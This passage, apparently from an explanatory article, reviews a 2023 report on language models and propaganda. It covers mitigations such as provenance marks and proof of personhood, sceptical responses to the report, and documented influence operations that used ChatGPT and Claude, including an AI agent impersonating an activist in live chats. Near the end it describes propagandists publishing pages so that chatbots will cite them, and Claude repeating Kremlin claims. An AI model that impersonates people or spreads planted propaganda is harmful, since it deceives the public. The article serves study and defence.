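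Restrictions are also much less effective when a free model is nearly as good, as Musser's cost analysis showed. So the report considered norms for deciding which models to release, such as a safety review before publication or a gradual release like that of GPT-2. Scientists have traditionally shared their work openly, and Goldstein and colleagues acknowledged that stricter norms could leave the knowledge with a few companies. The industry has not agreed to hold models back. OpenAI published open-weight models in August 2025, and by late 2026 the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, were only some months behind the strongest models available to the public. A company can still control access to its newest model, but a propagandist who loses that access can switch to a good open-weight model.

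Fixing security weaknesses was one of the few measures a company could take alone and without an obvious drawback. But it only matters while private models are better for propaganda than the ones anyone can download.

OpenAI has also changed how it handles the risk that its models will be too persuasive. Its Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. The first version listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, alongside cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and a model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three other kinds of ability. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave; by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and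 by investigating misuse, including influence operations.

Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI appeared to be changing its approach, and might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The article also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who attended the 2021 workshop. He welcomed the update overall but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which propagandists might well use. OpenAI still doesn't permit influence operations, but with persuasion removed from the framework, it relies more on catching misuse after a model's release and less on measuring beforehand how persuasive the model is.

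### Distribution

Goldstein and colleagues suggested that AI companies and social media platforms work together to identify posts written by a model. The AI company would store its model's output, and the platform would send it suspicious posts to compare. One match could expose a user's other accounts. Customers would find this less of a nuisance than strict vetting, but it would not work on encrypted services such as WhatsApp or on platforms that don't want to take part. Platforms would also need rules on what to do with a match, because companies have legitimate uses for AI text, such as customer service.

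Platforms could instead require proof of personhood, evidence that a human is behind an account. This might mean a live video, a fingerprint or other biometric check, or an occasional test before posting. It would disrupt accounts that post a model's output with no human involved. But an organization like the Internet Research Agency could pay people to pass the checks, and an account that had passed might then look more trustworthy. Strict checks would also threaten people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

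Government bodies that ask for public comments have a similar problem. A US government audit found that at some agencies up to 30 percent of the people whose email addresses appeared on comments denied having written them. Better identity checks would help, as long as they didn't deter the people whose views the agencies wanted.

The fourth mitigation at this stage, a provenance standard, shows where content came from instead of trying to detect AI. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, developed a standard for attaching a signed record to a file. The record can include who made the file, when, with what device and how it was later edited, and the cryptographic signature reveals tampering. This works for a photograph, but when someone copies a paragraph from a document into a social media post, the record isn't copied with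 it. Goldstein and colleagues thought fixing this might require changing the basic protocols of the web.

Industry and regulators have since made the same distinction between files and text. Companies have converged on C2PA for images, audio and video, InfoQ (2026) reports, and OpenAI adds both a C2PA record and an invisible watermark to its images. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the EU's code of practice calls for signed records on files but not on free-form text, and includes the caveat that no single method is reliable enough alone.

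Readers can't see any of these marks, so the AI Act also requires visible labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text published on matters of public interest, as the European Commission explained when it released the code in June 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* notes that this duty falls largely on whoever publishes the content, not on the AI company. A propagandist posing as an ordinary citizen has every reason to leave the label off, so the hidden marks matter more for influence operations.

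### The audience

Several studies suggest that media literacy lessons help people tell real news from false. But some lessons teach people to spot fake accounts by their repetitive posts or lack of personal details, mistakes that a language model can avoid. Goldstein and colleagues preferred teaching people to check claims, which helps whether a person or a machine wrote them. Checking claims may work less well against campaigns that only try to crowd out other news.

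Warning people that any account might be a bot can also backfire, because it adds to the distrust that influence operations may already cause and gives people an easy excuse to ignore arguments they dislike. In an experiment the report cites, people trusted Airbnb hosts' profiles equally whether they were told that all of them were written by AI or all by humans. When told that the set was mixed, they had less trust in the profiles they suspected were AI-written.

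The last mitigation was to give readers AI tools of their own. Aviv Ovadya, who attended the workshop, had proposed "contextualization engines", which would help people quickly find background on a claim or source. Other tools might point out flaws in an argument or cite evidence for their answers. Chatbots that search the web and cite sources are now common consumer products, though an answer with citations can still be wrong. Goldstein and colleagues also worried that people would choose tools that confirmed what they already believed, and that social media companies might block tools made by others.

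The report considered the audience important because measures aimed only at models and platforms do not reduce the demand for propaganda. Checking a claim takes effort, and the person who does it usually gains little. Sharing a false story can be entertaining and win approval from friends.

### The call for collective action

Goldstein and colleagues concluded that no mitigation was at once technically feasible, realistic for institutions to adopt, free of serious side effects and highly effective. They still thought mitigation was worth pursuing and proposed combining several partial measures, which would require AI companies, platforms, researchers and governments to work together. They called the US response at the time "fractured" because platforms followed different rules, academics lacked data, AI developers often knew little about propaganda, and no single government department was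 clearly in charge.

The clearest progress has been on marking AI content. The European Commission reported that about 190 organizations had signed the EU's voluntary code by the end of July 2026. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them, so the code covers most of the best-known Western developers.

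The US government has closed or cut back most of the offices that dealt with foreign influence campaigns. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, shut in December 2024 after Congress failed to renew its authority. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the office that replaced it in April 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which shared information about covert foreign campaigns with social media companies, in February 2025. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced plans to break up the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its core work elsewhere in the intelligence service. Trump administration officials argued that such work had led to the censorship of Americans. Republicans had made much the same accusation against the Stanford Internet Observatory.

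Social media companies have reduced their efforts too. Twitter made deep cuts to its safety staff after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, and Yoel Roth, another workshop guest, resigned the next month. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that outside researchers used to follow how posts spread on Facebook. It announced the end of its US fact-checking program the following January. Fact-checkers and the teams that hunt for networks of fake accounts do different jobs, so ending the program doesn't show that Meta stopped looking for influence operations. But outsiders have less data for finding campaigns that Meta misses, and an AI company that discovers a foreign operation among its users has fewer federal offices to report it to.

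## How was the report received, and have its predictions held up?

Early coverage tied the January 2023 report to ChatGPT, and later that year three scholars argued that such warnings were overblown. Propagandists have since adopted language models widely, as Goldstein and colleagues expected. There is still little evidence that the models have helped them change anyone's beliefs or votes.

### Early reactions

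The report came out on January 11, 2023. A CyberScoop article published the same day had a headline predicting that language models would "revolutionize" propaganda. In the article, Josh Goldstein warned against "threat inflation" and said that a useful tool would not automatically make a campaign effective. The article also mentioned a new study that found no meaningful relationship between Twitter users seeing the Internet Research Agency's posts during the 2016 election and changes in their attitudes, polarization or voting. At that point nobody had documented an influence operation that used a language model.

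The Platformer newsletter article *Can 'radioactive data' save the internet from AI's influence?* focused on two of the report's 14 mitigations. Its writer, Casey Newton, thought it sensible for platforms and AI companies to work together to identify AI text. He was also fascinated by radioactive data but sympathized with readers who would find the idea "bonkers".

In February, Vice published *OpenAI Proposes Government Restrict AI Chips to Prevent Propaganda Explosion*, a headline the report doesn't support. Controls on AI hardware were only one of the options the report listed, and four of its six authors came from outside OpenAI. The report said that extending US export controls beyond China "seems feasible", but it also called such controls a "blunt instrument". Vice quoted both passages and noted that OpenAI wasn't endorsing any mitigation, contradicting its own headline. Vice also mistook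 proof of personhood for a rule that humans must write all content.

The CSER researchers at Cambridge who had attended the workshop liked the report's cost model because it helped show where intervention would matter most. They wanted similar calculations of the time and effort readers spend checking what they read. They also asked how language models might make false content more expensive to spread, for example by helping platforms detect it.

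### ChatGPT came first

Goldstein and colleagues listed the arrival of easy public tools among their critical unknowns, because using a language model skillfully still took "operational know-how and infrastructure". OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, six weeks before the report appeared, so by publication a propagandist needed only a web browser and a free account.

The early release also affected what outsiders could learn about AI propaganda. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so propagandists who used it left records with the company, and most of what is now known comes from such records.

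### The case that the fears were overblown

The best-known sceptical argument is in *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023), which challenges the claims that generative AI would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and tailor it to individuals.

On quantity, they argued that extra misinformation spreads only if it was scarce before or if people wanted more than they could find, and that neither seemed true. False stories were already cheap to make and free to read, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. A small group consumed most of them, and its members differed from other users in their strong partisanship or low trust in institutions, not in their access. Conspiracy theories are available everywhere but more popular in more corrupt countries. People's attention is also limited, so most additional posts would go unseen.

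This argument applies best to people who go looking for false stories. It applies less well to a government agency that has to process every public comment. When Idaho sought comments on its Medicaid plan, a bot wrote more than half of them. Limited attention may even help a propagandist who only wants to crowd out an awkward story, as long as someone sees the posts. However, Goldstein and colleagues had already conceded part of the argument by treating demand and distribution as separate problems from writing.

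On quality, Simon and colleagues pointed out that propagandists could already make content look more reliable and often didn't bother. A polished article may also seem less authentic. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see the improved misinformation, and AI could help those outlets too. Simon and colleagues estimated that, because reliable news is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for misinformation to outweigh it.

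That estimate is about false content, but an influence operation can spread accurate content under a false identity. Propagandists can also publish in outlets people already read, as Russian military intelligence did using invented journalists. So low consumption of misinformation doesn't show that people rarely see covert propaganda.

Simon and colleagues were equally doubtful about personalization. They argued that targeted political messages have small effects that vary with the context, that models know little about individual users, and that the main cost is reaching people rather than writing to them. Goldstein and colleagues had also been unsure about tailored articles. The two groups disagreed mainly about chatbots that build a relationship with someone before trying to persuade them, which Simon and colleagues set aside as speculative.

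Simon and colleagues relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media. They acknowledged that the harm might be greater elsewhere.

### What propagandists have used language models for

OpenAI's first report devoted to influence operations, in May 2024, described five networks, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. They had used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles, translate text and fix code. None appeared to have gained much of an audience by doing so.

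AI companies rate the reach of such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020 and now uses as an investigator at OpenAI. Category 1 is for content that stays within one community on one platform, and Category 6 is the highest. The scale measures how far content spreads, so a high rating doesn't mean that anyone changed their mind. None of the five networks rated above Category 2.

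Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine more recent operations whose members used its model Claude.

| Target or theme | Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Main use of Claude | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking coordinator for a Wagner-linked influence group | Radio scripts, posts and staff contracts | 4 |
| Readers on six continents | A French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
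| Malaysian politics | A Turkish technology company | Software to run about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| Audiences of Russian state media | Four people supplying the outlets | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | Not rated |
| Iranian and foreign audiences | People at three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, manuals and posts | 3 |
| Rural Bangladesh | One person with 29 accounts | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
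| Iranians at home and abroad | People linked to an exiled opposition group | Posts, and live chats in a real activist's name | 2 |
| Kenyan politics | One person who also marketed retail brands | Batches of 50 tweets posing as public opinion | 1 |
| Sudan and the Muslim Brotherhood | One person linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Fake accounts, dossiers and UN testimony | 3 |

Most of this content drew little or no genuine engagement. The largest real audiences came through state media that already had radio or television channels. OpenAI reported a similar pattern in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and the posting account's popularity seemed to matter more than the text. Both findings support the sceptics' view that reaching an audience is harder than producing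 the content.

Propagandists also used the models for office work, which none of the report's seven predictions covers. The coordinator in the Central African Republic used Claude to score staff articles and recommend whom to fire. Iranian users drafted doctrine manuals, and a person linked to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit reports on what the user called "cyber special operations".

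### Are the campaigns reaching more people?

Some of OpenAI's highest ratings are recent. But in June 2026, five months before the US midterm elections, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts, probably from China, that rated only 1 and 2. They had joined an existing American argument over data centers. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI was not a neutral party, because it has sought money to build data centers. It also noted that OpenAI did not claim foreign propaganda was behind the opposition to them.

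In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed accounts promoting a supposed community of experts. The campaign rated a low 3. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* described its reach as modest but the amount of work put into making the institute look credible as striking.

In October, OpenAI disclosed two operations in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* and rated them 4 and 5. It had already given a 4 to a Chinese operation that planted articles in Latin American media, although Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, called the two October operations the first high-impact campaigns the company had reported.

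The Iranian operation used ChatGPT to revise English articles attributed to seven invented writers. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that the operation placed almost 100 of these articles, including an opinion column in a small Florida newspaper. The sceptics' argument about mainstream outlets doesn't cover cases like this.

The Russian operation got the higher rating but is less informative about AI. Its operators ran a front organization in Latin America and used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the organization published was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

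These are only the campaigns that were detected, and Anthropic says it chose notable cases, not typical ones. A propagandist who runs an open-weight model privately would leave no record with either company. For example, in the Chinese law enforcement case, OpenAI's model refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models that the propagandists ran themselves. Musser had predicted in a cost analysis that propagandists would respond to monitoring by switching models.

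### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly, a fake American news site in a Russian operation, offers the clearest evidence of how a language model changes an influence operation. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. Until September 20, the site copied stories almost word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. Then it began rewriting them with an OpenAI model. The researchers could date the change because the operators had mistakenly published some of the model's notes, including one about adopting a "cynical tone" toward the US government and NATO.

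After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand. Wack and colleagues used the busier period because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and comparing against those months would have exaggerated the increase. They couldn't rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time.

DC Weekly's range of subjects also grew. Its score on a measure of how many topics an average article mixed rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The site had relied on partisan sources that already had the slant it wanted, but once a model could add the slant, it could also take stories from more mainstream outlets. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles no less persuasive than the earlier ones. Since the earlier articles were copies of professional partisan writing, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive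 as human propaganda, but not more so.

AI probably contributed less to the site's biggest success, which was helping to spread a false story that Ukraine's President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated the story on social media. Wack and colleagues think the rewritten news served mainly to make DC Weekly look genuine. The operation quickly set up similar sites after it was exposed.

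### The GoLaxy documents

Leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, describe a more ambitious system. Researchers at Vanderbilt University analyzed the documents, and two of them discussed the documents with DiResta on a Lawfare podcast. The company's "Smart Propaganda System" was supposed to collect millions of pieces of data a day, build psychological profiles and generate lasting fake personas. The podcast also covered operations aimed at Hong Kong's 2020 protests and Taiwan's 2024 election.

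The documents are better evidence of what GoLaxy was building than of what it used. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) said only that the company "seems to be" using generative AI to build operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Any work on Hong Kong in 2020 came before ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence of what modern models add. GoLaxy has denied building a bot network or working on elections. No public evidence shows how many people the system reached or whether it persuaded them.

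### Can newer models change people's minds?

Newer models can persuade people in experiments, especially through conversation. In December 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published three experiments in *Science* with 76,977 participants in the UK. Each participant talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, the conversations moved opinion by about 9 points compared with a control group. A model set up to be as persuasive as possible moved it by about 16.

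Further training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Personalizing the arguments added less than one point on average, which supports the sceptics. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. About 30 percent of the most persuasive model's claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

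Research discussed by Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026) in *Scaling Laws* found that conversational AI can also shift which candidate voters prefer. These results strengthen the report's case for taking chatbots seriously, but the participants had agreed to have a conversation, whereas a propagandist has to get a stranger to start one and keep going. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (October 2026) accepted that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but still treated their influence on public opinion as an open question.

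### The seven predictions

| Prediction | Result by late 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger campaigns | Borne out for output, not audience | DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day |
| Cheaper versions of existing tactics | Borne out | Individuals now translate, rewrite and post at volumes that once took a team |
| More propagandists, of more kinds | Partly borne out | Users range from states to lone operators, but nobody has a count from before |
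| A larger role for hired firms | Partly borne out | French and Turkish firms used Claude, but their market share is unknown |
| New tactics | Partly borne out | A model held live chats while impersonating an activist |
| More credible and persuasive messages | Not yet shown in real campaigns | DC Weekly's articles stayed as persuasive as before |
| Propaganda that is harder to discover | Not yet shown | Investigators can study only the campaigns they find |

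The judgment on cost is based on output because no propagandist's budget is public. At its height in 2016, the Internet Research Agency's campaign published almost 1,000 items a week with a team of 400, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The person in Bangladesh automated much of the work with a program named "fake_news_3.py". The savings haven't necessarily changed propagandists' goals. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* concluded that AI had improved Iran's tactics without fundamentally changing its strategy.

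The impersonation case most closely matches the report's idea of a propaganda chatbot. The propagandists had Claude study about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts and then talk to the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know about the impersonation. Their shared AI agent also kept lists of banned words and approved sources, so it could work without a person directing each session. Researchers have warned about swarms of such agents that coordinate with little supervision, but in this operation a human committee still approved content.

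Anthropic linked the French agency's roughly 70 sites through shared hosting despite their varied wording, and many of the sites had published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another. Goldstein and colleagues had expected investigators to rely more on such behavioral clues. Using a commercial model also created a new risk of detection for propagandists, because Anthropic could sometimes see a campaign before it was published.

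### Propaganda written for chatbots

Some propagandists now appear to be trying to influence search engines and AI assistants. A marketing firm working for the Israeli government created a fake American think tank that published more than 100 reports in little more than a week. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes this as an apparent attempt to do so. If a chatbot cites such a report, the propagandist reaches a reader without a fake account.

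Chatbots sometimes repeat propaganda. When the ratings company NewsGuard asked Claude about false pro-Kremlin claims as an ordinary user might, Claude repeated the claims 15 percent of the time, citing Russian state-affiliated media in every case (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, 2026). In seven earlier audits, Claude had cited such sources in 4 percent of its answers to similar questions. State media also publish for human readers, so the increase doesn't prove that anyone was targeting Claude.

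Goldstein and colleagues did not foresee that a propagandist could publish a page and wait for a chatbot to find it, though they came close. They considered that someone might tamper with a model's training data, and they cited the users who corrupted Microsoft's Tay. But most of the models they studied couldn't search the web.
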